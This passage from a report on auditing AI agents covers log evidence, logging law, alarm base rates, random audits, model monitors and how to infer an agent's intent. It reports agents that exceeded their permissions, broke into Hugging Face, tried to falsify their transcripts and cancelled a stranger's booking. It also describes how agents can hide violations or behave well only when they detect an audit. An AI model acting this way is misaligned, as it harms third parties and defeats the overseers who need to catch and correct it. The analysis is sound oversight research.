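The proof still holds if R includes hashes, signatures and checkpoints, because the software computes all of them from the logged entries, which are the same in both histories. Cryptography on the audited party's own entries therefore cannot establish that the agent complied.

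Suppose the authorisation server logs that a person approved sending an attachment but leaves out the recipient. The log would be the same whether the person approved sending it to the outside lawyer or to the press address, so an auditor can't use it to show which recipient was approved. If only the agent's software recorded the approval, the auditor can't be sure that anyone gave it.

Auditors may rarely need certainty. If tests show that the harness fails to log one email in ten thousand, a clean log for March seems like decent evidence that a careless agent followed the rules that month, because any missing entries are probably unrelated to whether it broke one. Zhao's proof doesn't cover error rates estimated from tests, because the model leaves out sampling. But an evasive agent would omit exactly the emails that broke a rule, so a low overall rate of missing entries doesn't show that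 it complied.

### Breaches are easier to prove than good conduct

Suppose the agent sent 400 external emails with attachments in March. One authenticated email without permission contradicts the claim, even if the firm has lost the records of the other 399. Zhao proves that this verdict is correct in every history that fits the records, as long as the permission log is complete for the relevant period.

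To support the claim, the auditor has to match each of the 400 emails to a permission. If 399 match and the record for the remaining one is missing, the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true. The auditor also needs evidence that there were only 400 emails. The gateway log provides this only if no email can leave by another route.

An operator may therefore be able to prove a breach with patchy records, but can't use them to assure customers that none occurred. Even full records can assure customers only of the specific claim being made. The records could support the claim about emails even if the agent had uploaded a document to a website.

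### When the writers are unreliable

The proofs assume that the agent and its team might omit actions from their log but never invent any. They also assume that the independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, that the agent's team can't alter those records, and that any approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

If an independent writer makes mistakes, both firm verdicts become unreliable. If the gateway misses an email, the auditor can judge a false claim to be supported. If the authorisation server loses a permission without any sign of the loss, a compliant email can look like a breach. In both cases the auditor doesn't know that a record is missing, unlike in state D, where the auditor knew that an hour was missing.

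The assumption about accounts may also fail. An agent that operates an employee's browser might be able to click "approve" while the employee is signed in. The server would then log a permission that no person gave, and all three records would agree. If the agent may be evasive, approval should require something it can't operate, such as a separate device.

The assumption that nobody invents entries matters most in state C. The gateway's record shows that someone sent a document to the press address from the agent's account, and an entry in the agent's own log connects the email to the agent. If that entry could be false and people share the account, the auditor can't tell who sent the email, as in state E. Few firms would fabricate evidence against themselves, but software can write false entries by mistake, and someone with access to the log might want to blame the agent for their own email.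 A gateway that logs which program sent each email would remove this weakness too.

The impossibility result still holds under all of these failures. Dropping an assumption adds possible histories and removes none, so if two histories with the same records already required an "undecidable" verdict, they still do. Unreliable writers can therefore undermine a verdict of "supported" or "contradicted", but they never make it easier for an auditor to reach one.

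Zhao has not tested the method on a real deployment. One could test it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting fields or whole logs and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" where that is correct.

### How close current agents come

Nian and colleagues also propose ways to measure how well an agent system meets their list of requirements, which was mentioned earlier with the five premises. Zhao co-authored that study, so the two papers aren't independent support for each other.

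| Dimension | Question for the auditor | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the required fields for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases in the record, such as retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain from the user to the tool |
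| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | A scale from no protection to signed entries |

Nian and colleagues also prove that a rule is undecidable if the log lacks a field the rule depends on. An operator can therefore find some undecidable rules before running the agent by comparing the fields each rule needs with the fields the log will have.

The measure for actions is harder to use. Calculating the share of actions recorded requires the total number of actions, which the record can't supply. That total has to come from a second writer or from a test in which researchers already know what the agent did.

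Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results. In the first, a program scanned the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that systems with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. The connection is fairly weak, because a tool can accept a dangerous command and still log it correctly. The calls missing from SWE-agent's records are more direct evidence of poor logging in one of the six projects.

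The second set concerns whether good records would slow agents down. Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools, checks each tool call against the operator's rules before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Over 1,000 calls this took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 95 per cent of calls took under 14.7 milliseconds, so here too the delay is small compared with the time the model takes.

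Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). Like any tool gateway, it can miss what a script does once it is running.

The third set of results covers cases where the logs are gone and only the final text survives. Each agent was made to choose its words in a slightly different statistical pattern, which someone with the right key can detect afterwards. In groups of four to six agents, this identified the author of 82 to 87 per cent of the tokens, the short units of text that models produce.

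In a test that removed all agent identifiers, the method's score for attributing text to agents fell to between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent, while other methods scored at most 4.2 per cent. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time. If the score is simply the share of correct answers, the method would be of little use without identifiers, but the other methods' very low scores suggest that the measure is stricter. Even perfect attribution would show only who wrote the text, not whether anyone had approved sending it, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be used to check policies.

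The researchers built all three tools themselves. They never carried out a complete audit of one system, from its records to a verdict, so they have not shown that the tools work together.

### What the law and draft standards require

The EU's AI Act will require some operators to keep logs, but only for "high-risk" systems. These are systems with certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and certain products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, and one that summarises and emails documents may well not be. Several technical standards on logging are also in preparation.

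| Text | Status in early October 2026 | Requires a tamper-evident log? | Names an independent writer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Law, but not yet applicable | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Not mentioned in its summary | Not mentioned in its summary |
| prEN 18229-1 | Under approval | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| IETF draft on AI identity management | First working-group draft | Yes | No |

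*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and overseeing its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and these include the people who verified each result. For every other high-risk system, the company must work out which events and fields are relevant.

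artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. A harness that writes its own log could satisfy all three articles without a hash chain or a second writer.

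These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products, because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. It did not change the wording of the three articles.

The new regulation also limits who has to comply. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For some products in Annex I, the Commission can reduce the duties in Articles 12 and 19 if other product laws offer equivalent protection.

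Because Article 12 is so general, people disagree about how much it requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs don't capture. This is a plausible reading of Article 12's aim of traceability, but the text doesn't state it explicitly.

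International standards such as ISO/IEC 24970, which covers event logging in AI systems, could fill in the details. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it will define common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logs. The vote on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), closed on 10 February 2026, and Zhao reports that the standard entered its current stage on 28 August. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version.

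prEN 18229-1 is a separate European standard whose first part deals with logging. Zhao found it listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September 2026. If the EU recognises it as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it will benefit from a presumption that they meet the requirements it covers, so its details could matter more in practice than the wording of Article 12. Zhao had no access to the text of either standard, and it remains to be seen whether they ask for more than the Act.

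*AI Identity Management System* is an IETF draft from September 2026. It carries more weight than Sharif's individual proposal because an IETF working group has adopted it, but it is still work in progress and is not binding. It is the only one of these texts known to state explicitly that audit records must be tamper-evident. It also states that a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not an authorisation by itself and must be tied to a permission from the authorisation server.

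But the draft's seven minimum fields for an audit record include the requested action without details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields would meet the minimum but would not be enough to determine whether an agent broke the firm's approval rule.

Zhao suggests adding these details to the minimum fields. Guidance should also recommend that operators name a second writer for every kind of action with serious consequences, and routinely compare the two records. A second record creates another store of personal data, so Zhao would limit it to the fields the decision rule requires.

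## Whether anyone notices in time

The fifth premise is that someone checks the records in time. A breach is detectable if a careful reader of the records would find it, even if nobody has read them. By the time someone does, the harm may already be done. An auditor who finds an unapproved email in the log a minute after it was sent is too late to stop it, but may still prevent another. If the agent has only saved a file in the wrong folder, a weekly check may be soon enough.

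### Three incidents compared

The incidents of 2026 differ widely in how much the agents did and how long it took anyone to notice.

| | Hugging Face intrusion | AISI's test runs | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | At least one agent opened non-public files |
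| Date | 11–13 July | 25–28 July | 18 June |
| First to notice | Hugging Face | AISI's security monitoring | Apparently OpenAI |
| Delay | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began | Up to three days before the alert, then about an hour to contain the activity | The government learnt of it on 10 September, after twelve weeks |

The counts for Hugging Face come from METR, which worked from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. A small fraction of the activity is missing from both. Dubach (2026) mentions 17,600 agent actions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, but these are not messages, so the figure can't be used to check METR's counts.

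OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

- *26 May*: Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- *27 June*: A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
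- *5 July*: An internal service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew about. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- *8 July*: Agents set up a new message board and got onto the internet again.
- *11 to 13 July*: Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- *16 July*: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
- *19 July*: A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems.
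- *20 July*: OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in. It told the public the next day.

The alert of 19 July concerned activity that, according to OpenAI, had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert. OpenAI also needed the victim's help with the last step. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that they then learnt Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have identified the source without OpenAI.

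OpenAI's staff detected misbehaviour on 27 June and 5 July, before any of the harm to Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on warnings as well as a failure to notice them. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. The fifth premise, as stated, requires only a timely check, and there were at least two. To prevent harm, an operator also needs someone who understands what the alert means and has the authority to stop the agents.

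AISI responded much more quickly, and says it contained the activity within roughly one hour of discovering it. That hour doesn't include the time before discovery, and according to AISI's technical paper, the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. The paper refers to two cyber challenges and AISI's summary to one, but both give 122 runs and 19 actions. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) adds that the runs covered seven models.

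AISI knows of no real-world harm, but this is because the agents' attempts failed, not because the alert came in time. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one attack failed only because of how the agent's server was set up. If the server had been set up differently, the alert might have come after the damage.

The Australian case is the hardest to judge because the twelve weeks reported by Infosecurity Magazine include both the time OpenAI took to notice and the time it took to tell the government. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and acknowledged that the company should have told the government sooner. This suggests OpenAI knew for at least part of the twelve weeks. The article also refers to agents and websites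 in the plural, so there may have been more than one case.

It makes little difference to the people whose files an agent opens whether the operator hasn't noticed or hasn't told them, and they often have no right to be told. According to the same article, no general US law requires companies to disclose every incident of this kind, and China's rules require serious incidents to be reported to the authorities but not necessarily to the public. An organisation that wants to learn of such an intrusion promptly has to monitor its own systems, as Hugging Face evidently did.

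### Why most alarms are false

The largest of the three incidents went on for days without OpenAI recognising it, so even a large volume of misbehaviour can go unnoticed. Whether anyone notices depends a lot on how unusual the misbehaviour looks compared with everything else the agents do.

Most of Tether's blocks would be false alarms in ordinary use, and a detector that reads a whole company's logs has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the company's agents take a million actions a day and ten of them break a rule. The detector catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless actions. On an average day it raises:

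- real alarms: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
- false alarms: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

About one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the day's alarms take 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people.

A detector that caught every violation would hardly help, because it would add only one real alarm every ten days. The false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001 per cent, for half the alarms to be real.

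A second check on the flagged actions can get close to this. If it confirms 90 per cent of the real alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones, about nine real alarms and ten false ones remain. The company then misses about one more violation a day. The calculation assumes the second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first, but two copies of the same model reading the same log probably would.

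*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models regulators who use AI to monitor companies. In the model, investing only partially in AI monitoring can create a backlog of flagged cases rather than deter violations. When people must review each flagged case and there are too few reviewers, the false-alarm rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator monitors.

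The best signals are things that honest agents almost never do, because an alarm about them is probably worth investigating. AISI's monitoring, for example, flagged a test system connecting through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic is going. The alarm worked even though, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, passed their messages through an internal service that they were allowed to use for installing software. Their traffic was heavy, but it was normal for agents to connect to that service.

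The responders took the alert seriously and traced it to the right evaluation, so false alarms don't explain the decision of 27 June. Agents are supposed to attack things in cyber evaluations, which may have made the activity look more acceptable than it was.

### Checking a random sample

A company that can't review every action can review a random sample. If each violation has a chance *q* of falling in the sample, and the agent commits *k* violations, the chance that the auditor sees at least one is

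1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 5 per cent, the auditor has a 5 per cent chance of seeing any given violation and a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one of twenty. That chance reaches 95 per cent at 59 violations. If the agent keeps emailing client files to the wrong people, the firm will probably find out, but on average the first such email the auditor sees will be the twentieth. If the agent does one disastrous thing, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of missing it.

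The auditor may also look at a violation without recognising it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a calculation about organisations that handle personal data. An auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 safeguards each year and recognises a faulty one 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is

0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32

in one audit, and 1 − 0.68³ = 0.686 over three yearly audits. In the email example, if the auditor recognises only half the violations in the sample, the chance of catching at least one of twenty falls from 64 to 40 per cent.

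The book concludes that it is better to improve the recognition rate or the choice of what to inspect than to add auditors. Its formula alone doesn't show this. An auditor who recognised every fault would still catch only 40 per cent in a year, while one who inspected all 20 safeguards at the original recognition rate would catch 80 per cent. The argument depends on cost, since automated checks are cheaper to repeat than audits by people.

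All these figures assume that each violation has an independent chance of detection, which is often untrue. If the auditor samples whole sessions and the agent commits all twenty violations in one session, the chance of seeing any of them is back to 5 per cent. If the auditor's method can't recognise a certain kind of violation, repeating the audit every year won't help. And an agent that can tell when an audit is coming can behave well until it is over.

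### When the agent can see the audit coming

*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows how badly that last problem distorts the results. In its example, an agent summarises an inbox containing an attacker's email, which tells the agent to forward a security code to an outside address unless it sees an audit notice. The monitor audits a random 20 per cent of runs and shows a notice in each. In a simulation of 500 runs, the agent tried to forward the code in 79.2 per cent, but the audits found no violations, so the estimated rate was zero.

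The auditor's estimate is too low by

(1 − ε)(μ₀ − μ₁)

where ε is the share of runs audited, μ₀ the violation rate in unaudited runs and μ₁ the rate in audited ones. If the agent always breaks the rule when nobody is auditing and never does otherwise, an audit rate of 20 per cent gives an error of 80 percentage points. Auditing half of all runs still gives an error of 50 points. More audits reduce the error but don't make the estimate trustworthy, because the audited runs remain unrepresentative.

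In their simulation, Zhu and colleagues told the agent which runs the monitor would audit. They also tested real models and found that GPT-4.1 mini followed an attacker's instruction to watch for a visible audit notice. Hiding the notice solved that problem. Their monitor also took slightly longer when it ran an audit, which revealed that one was happening, but they did not establish that a real model would exploit this.

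The simplest protection is to decide which actions to audit only after the agent has carried them out, so that it has no sign of an audit to detect beforehand. This protects the accuracy of the estimate, but the audit comes too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

### More audits, better hiding

In an October 2026 working paper, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model an agent that can break a rule and also put effort into hiding that it did. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* summarises the main result, which is that more frequent audits deter some violations but give the agents that still break the rule more reason to hide it well.

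In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent loses 100 points if an audit finds evidence of a violation. It can hide the violation with 3 points' worth of effort, so that an audit finds evidence only one time in five. The agent picks whichever option, hiding the violation or not, loses it fewer points on average, counting the effort. It breaks the rule if it would gain more than it loses.

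| Share of actions audited | Average cost if open | Average cost if hidden | What a violator does | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 points | 3.4 points | Breaks the rule openly | 2% |
| 10% | 10 points | 5 points | Hides the violation | 2% |

With five times as many audits, an agent that would gain 3 or 4 points by breaking the rule no longer does so. But the auditor still catches only one violation in fifty, because the remaining violators now hide what they do. The number of violations found falls, and an operator who relied on that number might conclude that the agents had nearly stopped breaking the rule.

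If hiding destroys all the evidence, an agent never loses more than 3 points for a violation, however large the penalty and however frequent the audits. An agent that gains 4 points from breaking the rule will therefore break it every time. The earlier premises about records thus matter for deterrence as well as detection. A second writer that the agent can't reach preserves some evidence, so the threat of a penalty can still deter the agent.

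Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't learn beforehand what the auditor will check, and the provider can build a large enough penalty into the agent's objective. The last condition is hard for most operators to meet. A company that trains models can penalise violations in training, but a firm that rents a model to answer its email can't. It can restrict or replace the agent, but it isn't clear that the agent would treat either as a penalty.

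The result is theoretical, and Gans and Holden did not test it on real agents. The July incident fits it in one respect, which is that agents tried to defeat a check merely because they expected one. METR found that agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they believed, wrongly, that the evaluation's scorer would read them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained a successful falsification, always on a small scale. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may refer to different logs or different kinds of attempt.

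*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the same incident mathematically, also finds that a more credible check on where an answer came from gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence. It suggests supplementing audits with "honeytokens", pieces of false data that defenders plant in a database to expose anyone who uses them. Agents that suspect such traps may act more cautiously.

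Honeytokens also reduce false alarms, because no honest task requires opening a fake client file. But an agent that searches every file on a machine for a phrase will open the fake one too, even if its task is honest.

Gans and Holden also consider tasks that have no solution. An agent that gets credit only for finishing, and can do no worse than get none, has little to lose by breaking a rule. It has more to lose if it can also get some credit for reporting that it can't complete the task safely. OpenAI's figures suggest that this matters in practice. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

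### AI models that read the logs

People can't read a million actions a day, so AI companies have other models review them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement for agents that work inside these companies. Models called monitors read transcripts of what the agents did and flag suspicious activity. People then examine the flagged activity and decide how to respond. "Offline" means the review happens after the agent has acted.

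METR's investigation gives an idea of how well this works at scale. Two METR staff members and a contractor worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". The model that sorted the board's messages into categories was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR merged the two categories. The investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of access to AI models. The attack itself took about three days, though six may be reasonable for reconstructing a known incident.

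After the incident, OpenAI carried out a much larger review, using models to examine millions of earlier runs, including the agents' written reasoning. It found that some of the behaviour behind the attack had become more common during training. OpenAI says hindsight helped it get better at finding such behaviour. In May nobody was looking for agents that left each other notes, and it is harder to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour than to look for a known pattern.

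Monitors can also be biased. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that models are up to five times more likely to approve an action when it appears as their own previous turn. Operators who use the same model as agent and monitor should therefore at least present the agent's log as someone else's work. This may not remove the bias entirely, and using a different model as the monitor would be safer.

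Detection also depends on what the monitor can read. *Loss of Oversight* argues that monitoring actions alone is a useful baseline for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but isn't sufficient. An unapproved email to a press address is incriminating, but a command that installs a software package usually isn't, even if the agent has a bad reason for installing it. OpenAI plans to expand its monitoring of agents' reasoning for cases like this.

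None of these findings gives an error rate that an operator could use in the base-rate calculation above. The existing rates come from narrower tests, such as one by Dai and colleagues in which readers missed many altered records. A firm would have to measure both error rates for its own monitor, for example by planting violations.

### Stopping the action first

In July, OpenAI's agents went from running their first code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several of its clusters in under 13 hours. A daily morning log review could have missed all of it, and most random audits would have. When harm happens this quickly and can't be undone, only a check made before the action runs reliably comes in time.

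OpenAI offers such a check to customers of its coding agent, Codex. In "auto-review" mode, a second model reviews each tool call that needs elevated permissions and, if the call seems risky, blocks it or asks the user. The July evaluations ran without auto-review. OpenAI later applied it to a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

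This is encouraging but preliminary. OpenAI tested its own product on an attack it had already studied, and it used recorded runs, which have the same limit as in the Tether tests. When OpenAI closed one of the July agents' routes to the internet, they found another within days. A block that stops most dangerous actions might only have slowed them down.

Policy engines also check actions before they run, but they apply fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. With either kind of check, a false alarm interrupts somebody's work instead of only adding to a reviewer's queue. Used this way, the detector from the base-rate example would delay a thousand harmless actions a day.

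The solution is to have the detector check only actions that can't be undone, such as external emails, payments and permanent deletions. Suppose these make up 10,000 of the company's million daily actions and include all ten violations. The detector then raises about ten false alarms and ten real ones, which one person can review in under two hours. The company can leave the other 990,000 actions to later log reviews and random samples, because it can still reverse them.

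Some actions can go ahead after a fixed delay, without waiting for a verdict. For example, a firm could hold its agent's external emails for an hour, which gives a monitor time to read the whole session rather than a single tool call. Most recipients wouldn't notice the delay, but it wouldn't suit an agent that trades shares or answers customers in a live chat.

Checks before, during and after a task also catch different things. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, finds that people need to set an agent's limits before it starts, watch it while it works and reconstruct what it did afterwards, and that each step has limitations. A monitor that checks an action before it runs cannot see the consequences. If an agent deletes an old backup on Monday and the only remaining copy on Friday, the first deletion may look harmless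 when the monitor approves it.

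## What records show about an agent's intent

Suppose every check came too late, and a company finds this entry in its agent's log:

> 14:02 | agent 7 | database | delete table "customers" | succeeded

The company forbids its agents to delete live data without approval, and nobody gave any. The agent broke the rule, and on the weak reading of "regardless of intent" that settles the matter. But the managers also have to decide whether to switch the agent back on, and for that they need the cause. At least four causes would leave the same entry:

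- *A misread instruction.* An employee asked the agent to "clear out the old customer table", meaning a test copy with a similar name.
- *A planted instruction.* The agent read a support ticket in which an outsider had hidden an order to delete the table.
- *A test score.* The agent had to make a data-quality check pass. The check counts faulty customer records, and a database with no customers has none.
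- *A concealed goal.* The agent was trying to stop the company's billing and hid this.

Other records can narrow the choice.

| Further record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Whether the wording was ambiguous | Whether the ambiguity led to the deletion |
| Everything the agent read before 14:02 | Whether it contained a planted instruction | Whether the agent acted on it |
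| The check and its results | Whether the deletion made the check pass | Whether the agent deleted the table for that purpose |
| The agent's written reasoning | The reason the agent gave | Whether that reason drove the action |
| The database's own log | That the deletion happened, and when | The cause |

These records are better at ruling out causes than at confirming them. If the log has the full text of everything the agent read, including its long-term memory, and none of it contains a hidden instruction, then a planted instruction did not cause the behaviour. If there is a hidden instruction, the log shows only that the agent read it, and agents sometimes ignore such instructions. The same run may also contain an ambiguous request, a failing check and a suspicious ticket, any of which could have been the cause.

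An agent with a concealed goal could produce all of these records. An agent that wanted to stop the billing might even wait for an ambiguous request to use as an excuse.

### One deletion under several descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argues in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. Her example is a man who pumps drinking water into a house. Somebody has poisoned the source, and the man knows this. He is moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the tank and poisoning the people in the house, and all of this is one action. If he pumps in order to kill them, he poisons them intentionally. If he only wants his wages and is doing his usual job, then in Anscombe's view he refills the tank intentionally but doesn't poison anyone intentionally, although he knows about the poison. (That may not make him any less guilty.)

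The agent's action at 14:02 deleted a table, made a check pass and stopped the company's billing. The log supports all three descriptions of the action, but it doesn't show which of these effects the agent intended.

Another of Anscombe's examples fits logs even better. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but the man's list sets out what he intends to buy, while the detective's records what he bought. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes down that purchase as "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list. An agent's log is like the detective's list. Hash chains and second writers help to make it accurate, but even an accurate log is a record of what the agent did, not of what it intended.

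### What the agent would have done otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn the difference between aims and side effects into a test. They assume that the agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each way things could turn out, and picks the action with the highest expected utility (EU). To find out whether it chose action *a* in order to affect an outcome *O*, imagine that *O* will turn out as it would under *a*, whatever the agent does. If some alternative *a′* would then be at least as good, *O* was a reason for choosing *a*:

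EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O as it would be under a)

Suppose passing the check is worth 10 points to the agent, the effort of deleting the table takes away 1 point, and the agent cares about nothing else. Deleting the table gives it 9 points and doing nothing gives it 0, so it deletes the table. If the check were certain to pass anyway, doing nothing would give it 10 points and it would leave the table alone, so it deletes the table in order to pass the check. If billing were certain to stop anyway, doing nothing would still give it 0 and it would still delete the table, so stopping the billing is a side effect.

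An agent that cares only about stopping the billing gives the opposite results.

| What is certain to happen anyway | Agent that wants to pass the check | Agent that wants to stop billing |
|---|---|---|
| The check passes | Leaves the table alone | Deletes the table |
| Billing stops | Deletes the table | Leaves the table alone |

Both agents intend the table to be gone, because each needs that to achieve a further goal. If a colleague were about to delete the table, neither agent would delete it itself.

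An agent may also have two reasons for an action. If deleting the table also frees disk space that the agent needs, the agent might delete it even when the check is certain to pass. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the test to hold several outcomes constant at once, as long as each one is needed.

The difference between a means and a side effect matters in real cases too. In the Australian fitness-class incident, according to Axios, a man asked his assistant to move him up a waiting list. The assistant discovered that it could cancel other people's reservations and removed a stranger from the list. If the stranger had already dropped out, the assistant would presumably have had no reason to cancel anything, so the removal was a means of moving the man up, while the stranger's annoyance was a side effect. The assistant intended to take away the stranger's place, though nothing suggests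 that it was hostile to anyone.

Ward et al. (2024) develop this approach in *The Reasons that Agents Act* and use it to infer the intentions of language models and other trained agents from their behaviour. By their definition, an agent intends an outcome if a different way of acting would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed.

Both accounts require the agent to have reasonably stable preferences, which language models may lack, though neither requires it to be conscious. If a model deletes the table when asked to "clear out" but not when asked to "tidy up", the deletion may reflect a sensitivity to wording rather than any intention.

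### What reruns can add

The agent that wants to pass the check and the agent that wants to stop billing both deleted the table at 14:02. They differ only in what they would do under conditions that never occurred, so even a complete log of their actions in that run can't show which agent had which goal. The rule against leaking a client's information raised the same difficulty, because whether the agent broke it depended on what it would have written if the file had been different.

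An investigator can create the missing conditions by starting the agent again from the same point, on a copy of the database, and changing one thing at a time:

- Give the exact name of the test copy in the request. If the deletions stop, the agent had probably misread the original wording.
- Take the hidden order out of the support ticket. If the deletions stop, the agent had been following it.
- Tell the agent that the check has already passed. If it then leaves the table alone, it was after the score.
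- Run the billing from another database. If the agent loses interest in the table, it may have wanted to stop the billing.

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so each version needs many runs. If the agent deletes the table in 18 of 20 runs with the hidden order and in 1 of 20 without it, the order almost certainly matters. If deletions fall only from 18 to 12, the order isn't the whole explanation. There may also be two causes that are each enough alone. Removing either one then changes nothing, so the investigator has to remove both.

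Rare behaviour takes many reruns to study this way. If the agent deletes the table once in a thousand runs, the investigator needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Concealed goals are even harder to test for, because the investigator has to guess the goal first. An investigator would move the billing only if they already suspected that billing was the target. An agent that recognises the rerun as a test may also behave well until it is over, as with the audits that agents could predict.

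Reruns also require the same model. A research model that OpenAI calls HPIM accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. METR could not query the model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators had transcripts and could not test what these agents would have done under different conditions.

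### Should the law look for intent at all?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should not look for intent in the agent itself, because AI programs lack intentions in the sense the law relies on for people. If liability depended on the program's intent, the companies behind it could escape responsibility for harm. They propose objective standards instead. A court could compare the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same position, or treat the agent as if it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that build and use the agent would be held responsible for the harm.

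This approach works well for the deleted table. A reasonable database administrator would have asked before deleting live customer data, whatever was written in the request or the ticket. The company's customers can argue this without having to explain what went on inside the model.

One reply is that the law already attributes intentions to companies, which have no minds of their own, though courts usually infer a company's intention from what its employees knew and wanted, and there are no employees inside a language model. Another reply, based on the formal definitions, is that an agent that stops once the check has passed differs from one that carries on, whether or not a court calls that difference intention. Ayres and Balkin could accept this, since their argument is about how to assign responsibility.

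Their approach loses information, though. If the law presumes that agents intend every foreseeable consequence, it treats the agent that was trying to get a passing check the same as the agent that was trying to stop the billing. That is fine for compensating customers, but it doesn't help an engineer work out what to repair.

### Motives in the Hugging Face transcripts

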